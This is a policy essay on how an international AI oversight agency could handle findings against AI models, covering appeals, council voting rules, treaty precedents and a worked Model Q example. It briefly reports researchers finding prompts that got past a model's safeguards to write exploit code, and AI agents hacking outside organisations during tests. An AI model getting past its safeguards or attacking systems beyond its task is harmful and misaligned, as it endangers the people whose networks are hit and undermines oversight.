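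If a business replied that it had removed the dangerous capability from its own copy, staff could treat that copy as a new version, as they would any repaired system. They would also have to explain what it means when a model has no findings. The WHO's draft vaccine procedure states that a vaccine missing from its list has not necessarily failed and may not have been assessed. The same would be true of most open-weight models, because people can publish modified versions much faster than any agency could test them.

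## Appeal to political bodies

A developer or its government may make full use of the right of reply and still lose. Its remaining option inside the agency would be to ask the member states to set the finding aside. Governments have written many such appeals into treaties, and the appeals differ in six main ways:

- Who may appeal. States usually can and companies usually cannot. A country that thinks staff wrongly cleared a rival's system may have no right to appeal at all.
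- The grounds. Governments may be free to reconsider everything, including the science, or may have to keep to questions such as whether staff exceeded their mandate.
- The majority, and whether the states in the dispute can vote.
- The default rule, which settles what happens to the finding if neither side gets that majority.
- The interim effect, meaning whether a restriction applies while the appeal is pending.
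- The deadlines, both for lodging an appeal and for deciding it.

Early international organisations required every member to agree. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* traces the shift towards majority voting to technical unions in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Majority voting stops one country from blocking a decision alone, but it can still heavily favour one side, because whichever side wants to depart from the default outcome has to find the votes.

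### The IAEA's dispute clauses

The IAEA's model agreement lets a state take a question to the Board, and it also offers two ways to settle a dispute. Under paragraph 20, the state and the agency consult each other if either asks. If they still disagree, either can demand arbitration under paragraph 22. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If a side has not named anyone within 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint someone, so neither can block the tribunal by doing nothing. Two of the three arbitrators must agree, and their decision binds both sides. The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* puts the same clauses into treaty form for individual countries to sign.

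This otherwise strong appeal does not cover the decisions states fear most, which are the Board's paragraph 19 findings and any action the Board takes as a result. Under paragraph 18, the Board can also demand urgent action without waiting for arbitrators.

*Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements* (Fisher and Mayhew, 2023) explains that the exclusion was deliberate. Negotiators debated whether arbitrators should hear disputes about possible diversion, and decided that this would weaken the Board's power to judge non-compliance. Fisher and Mayhew list six countries that the Board had reported to the Security Council (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria). None could have used arbitration, because each case concerned the agency's inability to rule out diversion.

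The negotiators had good reason to exclude the Board's findings from review by a tribunal, since a government building a bomb could have used the review to gain a year. But the exclusion leaves an accused state with no independent body to correct the Board. The Security Council can decline to act on a report, but it considers threats to peace and does not check whether the Board read the evidence correctly.

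Neither the IAEA nor any state has ever used the arbitration clause for smaller disputes either. Fisher and Mayhew suggest that it could suit a case in which a government persistently obstructed inspectors. They also explain that both sides hold back because losing would damage the agency's credibility and make a state look petulant. They describe a similar decline in special inspections, which the IAEA can request when ordinary ones are not enough. North Korea refused one in 1993, and the agency has not requested one since. Using a procedure seems more hostile the longer it has gone unused. An AI agency could avoid this by automatically putting every restriction on its council's agenda, so that nobody would have to make an accusation to get a review.

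The Board also has wide discretion over what it calls non-compliance. The Secretariat's draft of paragraph 19 mentioned compliance, but member states had the reference removed. The remaining test is whether the agency can verify, and Fisher and Mayhew note that a country could fail it innocently, for instance because inspectors could not safely reach a reactor in a war zone. They think the vagueness may be useful because the cases have differed so much. But it also lets governments treat similar conduct differently without having to explain why.

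### South Korea in 2004 and Iran in 2005

Critics of the IAEA often accuse it of doing that. In August 2004, South Korea declared nuclear experiments that it had not previously reported. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*, South Korean scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and later used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium. Gareth Porter of Inter Press Service compared these experiments with Iran's and argued that the Board had applied a double standard. He stressed that the South Koreans had enriched some uranium to 77%, close to weapons grade.

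| | South Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden work | Uranium conversion, laser enrichment and plutonium separation, between 1982 and 2000 | Uranium conversion, laser and centrifuge enrichment and plutonium separation, over about 18 years |
| Natural uranium in the secret laser experiments | 3.5 kg | 8.0 kg |
| How the agency learned of it | South Korea's own declaration | An opposition group exposed secret sites in 2002, and Iran then admitted more |
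| Situation when the Board decided | No sign that the experiments had continued | Iran had restarted uranium conversion a month earlier |
| Board's decision | Statement of "serious concern" on 26 November 2004, without a vote | Finding of non-compliance on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions |
| Report to the Security Council | None | February 2006 |

The cases did differ in some ways. Iran had concealed a much larger programme, bought centrifuge technology from a smuggling network and given inspectors false accounts. In South Korea's case, the Board welcomed the government's corrective actions, according to the IAEA. Arms Control Today reported that the government blamed scientists who, it said, had acted without senior officials' knowledge. In a confidential agency report seen by the Los Angeles Times (2004), inspectors said they had found no evidence of a South Korean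 weapons programme.

These differences justify a milder response to South Korea, but they do not explain why the Board made no finding at all, because a country breaks its agreement by enriching any amount of undeclared uranium. The fairest comparison is with Romania, whose new government asked for an inspection in 1992 because it suspected that its predecessor had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, but only for information. South Korea's conduct was similar or somewhat worse, and the Board could have handled it the same way.

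Diplomacy probably affected the decision not to refer South Korea. Its vice foreign minister asked the Board not to refer his country, and Western diplomats said it "would lose face", according to Dawn's *Seoul urges UN not to report it to council*. North Korea was already citing the experiments as a reason to delay talks about its own weapons. VOA's *IAEA Will Not Refer Seoul to UN Over Nuclear Experiments* (2004) noted that the agency was also considering whether to refer Iran. South Korea had a seat on the Board, and in September 2005 it voted for the finding against Iran.

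Iran's own case is better evidence that politics affected the timing. The Board knew about most of the breaches by November 2003, but chose not to find non-compliance while three European governments were negotiating with Tehran. It made the finding almost two years later, after Iran had restarted uranium conversion, although it cited largely the same conduct.

The charge of inconsistency therefore seems right about the Board's findings but weaker about what followed them. An AI agency's council could reduce the problem by voting separately on whether a finding is valid and on what to do about it. Governments could then be lenient with a cooperative country without rejecting a valid finding. They should also have to explain in writing why they treated a case differently from an earlier one. A country whose conduct is in question should not vote.

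### Votes that need three-quarters

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a safeguard against abusive challenge inspections, but it is deliberately hard to use. After a state requests an inspection, the OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Three-quarters of all Council members must vote to stop the inspection, and neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision.

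The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Preparations continue in the meantime, and if the 12 hours pass without those votes, the inspection goes ahead. An absent or undecided member therefore helps the requesting state. If both countries in the dispute sit on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not voting to stop it.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, a state requesting an inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. A council that was about evenly divided would block an inspection under this treaty but allow one under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

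The stopping vote, like the Convention's reporting deadlines, has never been tried, but the principle suits AI because a few hours can be enough to delete or move a model. Governments could still stop a plainly malicious request, but a country with something to hide would be unlikely to get enough votes to block one.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, applied the same idea to findings. Its enforcement branch had ten members, who served in a personal capacity and decided whether countries had kept to their obligations. A country could appeal to the conference of all parties only against a decision about its emissions target, and only if it believed the branch had denied it due process. It had 45 days to appeal, and the decision stood in the meantime. The conference could override the decision only by a three-quarters vote of the parties present and voting, and it then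 had to send the case back to the branch rather than make its own decision.

Croatia tested this procedure. It had added 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to its 1990 emissions figure, which would have given it a larger allowance. An earlier climate conference had allowed the addition under the Protocol's parent treaty, but in November 2009 the enforcement branch ruled that this permission did not apply under the Protocol and suspended Croatia from emissions trading. Croatia appealed in January 2010. The parties discussed the appeal in December 2010 but reached no decision. Croatia withdrew it in August 2011, and the branch restored its trading rights in February 2012, after Croatia corrected its figures.

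The narrow grounds and high majority worked as intended, since governments did not rewrite a technical ruling to help a fellow government. But Croatia's main complaint was that the branch had misread an earlier decision, and the grounds for appeal hardly covered that. Croatia also got no answer about due process. The conference met once a year and had no deadline for deciding, while the suspension continued for over two years.

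An appeal like Croatia's would be almost useless to an AI developer, because the developer's product would be obsolete before anyone voted. A finding can reasonably stay in force during an appeal only if the appeal is quick. The agency would need a council that could meet within days. If the council missed its deadline, the case could pass automatically to an independent reviewer.

### From a council to a court

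A state with few allies may prefer judges to diplomats, but under the Chemical Weapons Convention an accused state cannot take the OPCW to court on its own. Article 14 leaves most disputes to negotiation. The Executive Council can offer its help or recommend a time limit, and two states can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both agree. The Council and the Conference can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it.

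Aviation law has a more direct route. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, the ICAO Council can decide a dispute between states, and the losing state can appeal to the International Court of Justice. The Council consists of 36 governments, and none can vote on a dispute to which it is a party.

In July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands complained to ICAO in March 2022 that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's Council upheld their claims on 12 May 2025, the first time it had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. It adopted its full decision on 30 June, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September.

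The Court took two years to decide its previous ICAO appeals, which arose from the blockade of Qatar and ended in 2020. At that pace it would rule on MH17 in the autumn of 2027, more than five years after the complaint and 13 years after the attack. In the Qatar cases the Court considered only whether the Council had jurisdiction. For MH17 it may also have to consider how far to accept facts that governments found by vote, which would be the hardest question in any appeal about an AI system.

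The Court's approach to these appeals has been almost the opposite of Kyoto's. It has asked whether the Council reached the right legal result, and has given little weight to procedural complaints as long as the process was basically fair. This approach suits a dispute about mandate, such as whether a treaty on capabilities lets staff restrict a model for its propensities, but judges would be poorly placed to decide whether 26 successes in 40 attempts proved the capability.

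Under the Chicago Convention, whether a decision stays in force during an appeal also depends on its subject. Normally an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the Court has ruled. But if the Council has decided that an airline is not complying with the Convention, that decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Council decides otherwise. Passengers would be in danger if an unsafe airline could keep flying by appealing. An AI treaty could likewise keep restrictions on dangerous models in force during an appeal while suspending other orders, such as a demand for compensation.

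### MIRI's draft agreement

Researchers have begun to draft treaties that would give an international body power over AI training. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. They present it as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate something different.

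The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and requires approval for those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before training it. Once a run has started, the staff of the agreement's Coalition Technical Body can order a pause if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until they consider it safe to continue. The draft does not define "worrisome" or set a standard of proof.

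An Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, sits above the staff. The Council's own actions require unanimous agreement, but any single member can veto a staff decision. A member does not have to give reasons for a veto, and the draft sets no deadline for using it.

Suppose the staff paused three training runs, in California, Beijing and Paris. The United States could lift the first pause and China the second, however strong the evidence. France would have to persuade one of them to veto the pause in Paris, and both have companies that compete with the French developer. The draft's dispute procedure would hardly help, because it is designed for complaints by one country about another, not about the staff.

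Either power can also prevent a run from starting. Any run that needs approval must have written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either inspector can refuse without giving a reason, and the draft provides no appeal. China could therefore stop an American run before it began but could not keep a staff pause in force against an American veto. Each government might refuse the other's runs just to gain bargaining power.

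Emergency changes to the rules, by contrast, lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately lower the computing limits, lower the size at which chip clusters must be monitored, or widen the definition of banned research. Because the Council has two members and must decide unanimously, either government can end a change by doing nothing. A developer that disliked a lower limit could therefore lobby one government to let it lapse.

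The draft makes these changes temporary so that staff can act quickly without gaining permanent power. In their comments, Scher and colleagues worry that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions. They also argue that no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China. This is a serious argument for the veto, because neither country seems likely to let foreign staff halt its leading laboratory indefinitely. But the veto would also give the agency the least power over the two countries whose systems it would most need to assess.

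The same problem affects inspections. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless there are 31 votes to stop them. But their draft requires the Council to approve an inspection by consensus, so a Council member can prevent one on its own territory.

The draft requires a country that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines hoping that other countries would wait for a ruling before acting alone. But the draft sets no deadline for the ruling, so a country could answer on the fifth day and then wait indefinitely while the two Council members disagreed.

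MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the agreement would recognise a right, if other methods fail, to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. The Council would review whether each operation was necessary and proportionate, but it would need consensus to find a violation. A Council member that carried out an operation could block a finding against itself, because the Council's voting rules don't require members to stand aside in their own cases.

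### A council with majority votes

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a different draft treaty online with their 2025 book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Article III* would create an agency with a conference of all members, a 15-member council and a technical secretariat. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says this structure comes from the OPCW. The council's voting rules come from the IAEA.

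| | MIRI draft agreement | Book treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China, who may add others | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Body of all members | A review conference every three years | A conference that meets at least once a year, with one vote per state |
| Overruling the staff | Any Council member may veto | A majority of the council |
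| Emergency changes after 30 days | Lapse unless the Council approves by consensus | Lapse unless a majority approves |
| Challenge inspections | Consensus | Majority |

The five permanent members would have guaranteed seats on this council but no veto. If the council could not reach consensus on a secretariat proposal within 24 hours, it would decide by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could keep an emergency restriction in force, though at full attendance it would take eight.

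A French developer would have a better chance here than under the MIRI draft, since its government would have a seat and could look for allies among 14 others. The United States and China would have a worse chance, because either could lose a vote about its own most valuable company to countries with no leading laboratory. Both would probably demand a concession, such as a higher majority for restrictions lasting more than a few months. The treaty also sends every emergency change to the council, even if no one objects, which avoids the stigma that has kept states from using the IAEA's arbitration clause.

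### One vote under three default rules

The default rule can decide an appeal when neither side has a majority. Suppose the staff of an agency with a 15-state council find that a new system can break into well-defended computer networks. The finding bars the developer from releasing the system, and the developer's home state, which sits on the council, appeals. Seven members support the finding, six oppose it and two abstain. A majority of all members is eight votes, so neither side has one.

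| Default rule | Effect of the vote | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| The finding stands unless a majority overturns it | Opponents have six of the eight votes they need | The staff, and the system stays off the market |
| The finding lapses unless a majority confirms it | Supporters have seven of the eight votes they need | The developer, which may release the system |
| Any member may veto the finding | The home state vetoes it | The developer, which would also have won if the other 14 members had supported the finding |

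With two countries abstaining, neither side has enough votes, so the default decides the outcome. If the finding stands by default, the home state has to win over both abstaining countries to overturn it. If it lapses by default, the finding's supporters need only one of them to keep it. If only votes for and against counted, as they would in the book treaty, supporters would win seven to six, and the finding would survive under either rule.

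A rough calculation shows the same pattern over many cases. Suppose each of the 15 members independently supports a finding with a probability of 45%, opposes it with a probability of 40%, and otherwise abstains. If findings stood unless eight members opposed them, about 79% would survive. If findings lapsed unless eight members supported them, about 35% would survive. If all 15 members had a veto, about one finding in 2,000 would survive. If only two members had a veto, 36% would survive, but those two could always protect their own companies. Real governments follow their allies, so the true figures would differ, though the ranking of these rules would probably be the same.

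The same voting rules favour different parties when the appeal is against a clearance. Suppose the staff decide that the system is safe, a rival country appeals, and the council again divides seven to six in favour of the staff, with two abstentions. If findings stand by default, the developer now wins. If they lapse by default, the clearance disappears. The developer would then have to keep its system off the market if the treaty requires permission before release, but would lose nothing if the treaty allows the release of anything the staff have not restricted. If council members had a veto under a treaty that required permission, any one of them could block every product from a competing country.

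For an urgent restriction, the safest default seems to be that the finding stands unless a majority of the states outside the dispute overturn it. The default rule for the UN Ombudsperson's recommendations gives similar protection. A mistaken pause of a few weeks usually does less harm than the release of a dangerous model. That argument weakens over time, as staff get the chance to test again and the developer's losses grow. After perhaps six months, the default could change so that the finding lapses unless the council confirms it. The council should decide only whether staff kept to their mandate and followed the procedure, and leave disputes about the tests to the scientific panel.

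Governments could still get around such rules through their control of appointments. In the book treaty, ten of the 15 council members can dismiss the Director-General. If overturning a finding took three-quarters of the council, or 12 votes, a government with only ten votes could threaten to dismiss the Director-General unless the finding was withdrawn. Dismissal should therefore be at least as hard as overturning a finding, and the council should not be able to vote on dismissal while an appeal is pending.

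## The order and timing of the checks: one finding followed through

Croatia's appeal ran for a year and a half without a decision, and few AI models stay important for that long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of AI capability. Seventeen models took the lead on this index between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for more than 98 days. These figures somewhat overstate the turnover, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even if the rise is within the margin of error.

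A model can still be dangerous after a more capable one is released, and customers may go on using it for years. But an agency with slow procedures would still be arguing about old models while newer ones went unexamined. The agency therefore has to run some of the checks at the same time and leave others until after its staff have acted.

### An illustration: Model Q

This case and its numbers are invented. A developer has given a few hundred business customers access to a new system, Model Q, and plans a public release. The agreement restricts any system that can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Under its definition, a system can do this if it completes at least half of a set of simulated attacks on an electricity company's network. Days are counted from the first test, so the 17-day reply period proposed earlier begins on day 11.

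| Day | Who acts | Document | Outcome in the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff | Test plan, with scoring rules and the hash of a sealed copy | Testing starts. If the developer had refused access, staff would have reported the refusal |
| 8 | Staff | Test report | Model Q completes 27 of 40 attacks |
| 11 | Two outside scientists on call | Short opinion after a three-day check | They see no obvious fault. If they had, staff would have tested again |
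| 11 | Director-general | Pause order and draft finding | Customers lose access for up to 30 days |
| 14 | Developer | List of simple errors | Four successes relied on a password that staff had left in a file by mistake |
| 15 | Second laboratory | Re-test plan | It starts 100 runs on a corrected network |
| 21 | Home state and developer | Written replies | They argue that the test network had no defenders |
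| 23 | Staff, with a panel member | Record of the hearing | The developer asks to wait for the re-test and gets one more week |
| 31 | Second laboratory | Re-test report | Model Q completes 63 of 100 attacks. With 35, staff would have withdrawn the draft |
| 34 | Expert panel | Published opinion | The evidence supports the finding only for networks without active defenders |
| 35 | Director-general | Final finding, with the replies attached | Identified business customers regain access, but the public release stays blocked |
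| 42 | Home state | Appeal | It argues that the agreement does not cover models sold only to businesses |
| 49 | Council of 15 states | Decision with reasons | Five of the other 14 members vote to overturn the finding, three too few, so it stands |

Each check in this illustration changes the evidence or the conclusion. The first result, 27 of 40, has a 95% interval of about 52% to 80%, just above the 50% threshold. Without the four faulty successes, the interval includes 50%, whether staff count those runs as failures or discard them. The developer's correction therefore removes the statistical basis for the draft, and the re-test restores it with an interval of about 53% to 72%. The panel then narrows the conclusion, because success against an undefended network is weaker evidence about attacks on a company with its own security team.

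The procedure takes seven weeks, the same as the median lead on Epoch AI's index. That leaves almost no slack, and a real case would probably overrun.

### Whether to review before acting

On day 8 of the illustration, the director-general has an alarming result that nobody outside the secretariat has examined. She could order a restriction immediately or wait for a review. A simple comparison of costs needs five quantities:

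- *p*, the chance that the finding is wrong
- *r*, the chance that a review catches the error
- *E*, the cost of acting on a wrong finding
- *D*, the cost of each day's delay if the finding is right
- *T*, the number of days the review takes

If she acts immediately, the expected cost is *p* × *E*. If she waits, she still incurs *E* whenever the finding is wrong and the reviewers miss the error, and she incurs the cost of delay whenever the finding is right. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p* × (1 − *r*) × *E* + (1 − *p*) × *D* × *T*. Waiting is cheaper if

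*p* × *r* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *D* × *T*

Suppose the chance of error is 0.1, reviewers catch half of all errors, a wrong restriction costs $200 million and each day of delay costs $2 million. The left side is $10 million. The right side is $54 million for a 30-day review, so she should act first, but only $5.4 million for a three-day review, so in that case she should review first. The two sides are equal at about five and a half days. A 30-day review would fail the test even if it caught every error.

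A quick review probably catches fewer errors than a slow one. The three-day check is worthwhile only if it catches at least 27% of errors, and a further day only if it raises that share by at least nine percentage points. Reviewers on call should therefore start with the faults they can find fastest, such as a wrong model version, a leaked answer or a broken scoring script.

The rule leaves out several things that could reverse the answer. It assumes that reviewers never persuade the agency to drop a correct finding. If they did so for 5% of correct findings, and each such mistake cost 1,000, the expected cost of any review would rise by 45, and even the three-day check would fail the rule's test. The rule also counts every day of delay equally, although the day someone steals or publishes the weights could matter more than all the others. It adds together losses that fall on different people.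 The developer bears most of *E*, while hospitals and power companies in countries with no AI industry might bear much of *D*.

Any assessment of the harm from delay should also take into account the good a model does in the meantime, which may be considerable in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos model. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI is finding such flaws in large numbers. Defenders who lose access to a model like that can no longer use it to find them.

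Nobody would know the five numbers precisely either. The developer would exaggerate the cost of a wrong restriction, and the agency's staff would underestimate their own chance of error. The agency could limit disputes about the numbers by setting standard values for each type of case in advance and recording how many of its findings later proved wrong.

### Temporary measures that expire

So far, the cost of a wrong restriction has been fixed at 200, but in practice it depends on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose the 200 comes from keeping Model Q off the market for 100 days, after which it would be obsolete anyway, so each day costs the developer 2. The director-general then has a third option, which is to pause the model immediately and complete the review during the pause.

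| Option, with a 30-day review where there is one | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Restrict immediately, with no review | 0.1 × 200 = 20 |
| Review first, then restrict | 10 + 54 = 64 |
| Pause immediately and review during the pause | 0.1 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 200) = 13 |

The pause has the lowest total loss because it avoids the danger of delay if the finding is right, and because the developer loses 60 instead of 200 if reviewers catch an error. Adding a three-day check before the pause lowers the total slightly, to 11.9, if that check also catches half of all errors. If it caught less than about 42%, the director-general would do better to order the pause immediately. An expiring measure weakens the case for reviewing first because it reduces the loss from errors that are later corrected.

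The calculation depends on someone completing the review. An open-ended pause gives staff little reason to hurry and leaves the developer to plead for it to end. If the pause ends on a fixed day, staff must produce evidence by then or let the model return. Thirty days, which MIRI's draft also allows for emergency changes to its thresholds, is long enough for the re-test in the illustration but not for much more. The treaty should not count any day when the developer withholds records or access, since the developer could otherwise wait for the pause to run out.

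### A real order without prior review

In June 2026, the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one Anthropic AI model, before any wider review. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. The company released both versions on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. With these prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

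On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, with immediate effect. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, objected that officials were making policy through private letters to individual companies.

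During the shutdown, Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. It reported that many of them found the same vulnerabilities and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration. Reviewers could probably have made that comparison in about three days. If Anthropic's results are right, each day of delay risked little harm, and the rule clearly favours a short review first. But the company had an interest in that conclusion, and on 12 June officials may not have known whether the same trick would unlock something worse. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic later trained a filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless requests.

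Tech Policy Press called export controls a "blunt tool", and this order's effect was much wider than its wording. An AI agency could agree in advance with each developer on which partial restrictions the developer can carry out, such as limiting a model to identified customers. A temporary pause would then be less likely to accidentally become a total shutdown.

Delay for review does the least harm before release, when few people can misuse the model. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which the government may get access to models up to 30 days before release, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains. If early access cut the daily harm from delay from 2 to 0.2, a 30-day review would pass the test, by 10 to 5.4. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),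 an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, expected some people to object to the length. Their objection would have some merit, because the rule ignores what the developer of a harmless model loses by waiting. Models can also be dangerous before release, since AI agents have already hacked outside organisations during companies' own tests.

### Where the checks get in each other's way

Re-testing can outlast the reply period. In the Model Q illustration, the home state and the developer write their answers on day 21, ten days before the second laboratory reports. The extra week lets them comment separately on the new results before the panel gives its opinion. If the result were closer to the threshold, the laboratory would need several times as many runs and might not finish before the pause ends on day 41. The director-general should be able to renew the pause once, for a fixed period, but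 only if the laboratory started promptly, so that staff can't keep a model off the market by being slow.

The panel may cause another delay if it relies on a point that nobody has raised, because the developer and its government should then have a day or two to answer. Without that chance, they might use their appeal to argue a scientific question that the council is poorly equipped to decide. The illustration doesn't need this extra time, because the panel narrows the finding on day 34 on the grounds that the test network had no defenders, which both sides had already discussed.

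A new version of the model can make the appeal pointless. Suppose that on day 40 the developer replaces Model Q with Model Q2, which refuses to attack networks. On day 49 the council would be voting on a system that no one uses. If it dropped the case, staff could misread their mandate in the same way every few weeks without ever getting a ruling. In *Southern Pacific Terminal v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1911), the US Supreme Court ruled on a regulator's order that had already expired, because such short-term orders were "capable of repetition, yet evading review". An AI agency's council should likewise decide any appeal about the limits of the mandate, even if the model is no longer in use.

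The developer could also escape the restriction by releasing a slightly altered Model Q under another name. A version trained from a restricted model should therefore inherit the restriction until a short test shows that it lacks the capability. Staff should start writing new tasks for that test on day 11, when they send out the records of the old ones. To stop staff from ordering a fresh pause for every update, the treaty could cap temporary pauses at, say, 60 days a year for closely related versions, unless staff have new evidence.

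### When staff find no danger

Suppose instead that the imaginary Model Q had completed only 8 of 40 attacks and staff had cleared it. The developer would start selling it, and its government would be content. If the testers had missed the capability because they used poor tools, neither would have a reason to point out the mistake. The right of reply and the appeal would both be useless, because only the developer and its government could use them.

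Other member states have an obvious motive to challenge a clearance, and a treaty could easily let them. Some would use that right to slow a competitor. Electricity companies and hospitals would have a stronger claim to challenge it, since they would suffer the attack, but few could test a model themselves. Staff who disagreed with the clearance could file the written dissent proposed earlier.

The best evidence may come from independent researchers and other companies. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 within days of its release, though it concerned the model's safeguards, not the underlying system's capabilities. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, and told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global.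 Whether or not Jassy raised concerns, he can reach senior officials much more easily than a university laboratory can. A formal procedure would let companies and laboratories submit evidence on the same terms and leave a record of it.

To discourage careless or malicious challenges, an AI agency could require challengers to submit a recorded run that another laboratory can repeat on the same version of the model. It could also ask how much the model adds to what people can already do. Anthropic proposes a similar question for grading ways around a model's safeguards, where a method would score low if weaker models could achieve the same result. Staff would answer each challenge within a week, and if they refused a re-test, an independent reviewer could order one.

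A challenge should not normally suspend the clearance, because outsiders' claims would be wrong more often than staff findings. If 80% of challenges were mistaken and the other values stayed the same, a 30-day review would pass the test by 80 to 12. A challenger who showed that Model Q had completed a full attack would justify an immediate pause, because that challenge would be much less likely to be mistaken.

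Some mistaken clearances would go unchallenged, so the agency should also re-test some cleared models without waiting for a challenge. Re-testing a random sample would mainly show how often staff were wrong. If a second laboratory re-tested a random one in ten cleared models and caught half of the errors among them, it would find only 5% of all mistaken clearances. The agency could catch more by concentrating on models that scored just below the threshold or that testers had only limited access to.

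A clearance can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because better harnesses may bring out abilities that nobody could demonstrate when staff tested it. Clearances should therefore expire, perhaps after six months, and sooner if new tools greatly improve the results of similar models. By then many customers may have moved to a newer system, and the developer might prefer to retire the old model rather than have it tested again.

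## Whether checks lead states to accept findings

A finding can pass every check in the treaty and still fail because governments ignore it. The case for the checks rests partly on the claim that governments will accept staff judgments more readily after a fair procedure. "Accept" could mean several things:

- A government agrees that the finding is true.
- It complies, for example by making a developer withdraw a system, whatever it thinks of the evidence.
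- It votes to uphold the finding when the case reaches the political body.
- It stays in the agreement after losing.

A government can agree with a finding, comply with it or stay in the agency without doing the other two. Croatia, for instance, eventually corrected its emissions figures without necessarily agreeing with the ruling against it. In an emergency, an AI agency would mainly need compliance, because a pause works even if the developer's government thinks the agency's staff are wrong. Over several years it would also need members to stay, since staff cannot test systems in a country that has left.

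### What surveys of the public measure

Most experiments on this subject measure people's general confidence in an organisation, which is not one of the four. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States through online panels in late 2016. Respondents rated their confidence in the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 0 to 10. Everyone except a randomly chosen control group first read a short hypothetical statement, such as that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. About 820 people saw each kind of statement.

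| What the statement described | Average rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Transparent decision-making | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

All six effects are statistically significant, and procedure and results both matter, but the effects are small. The smallest is for the statement about an equal say, which is the only one about fair procedure.

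An AI agency would probably resemble a security body more than the IMF. On military conflict, only the statements about transparency and domestic democracy had significant effects, and on climate change none did. The results for each issue are based on fewer answers, so the survey could have missed small effects. The transparency result gives some support for publishing reasons. None of the statements mentioned a right of reply, a scientific review or an appeal.

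Dellmuth and colleagues think the effects may be larger outside the experiment, because people would hear about an organisation's qualities repeatedly. However, nobody in the experiment contradicted the statements, whereas an accused government would tell its citizens that the hearing was a sham. Other research has found that people take cues from political elites when they judge international organisations.

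Three further experiments, in Germany and the United Kingdom with 3,000 participants each, studied public support for agreements on cross-border air pollution. Procedure and results again both affected support. Promising good results did little to change people's opinion of the procedure, but people tolerated poor results less when the procedure was also poor. If this holds for AI, a sound procedure might protect an agency's reputation after its staff made a mistake.

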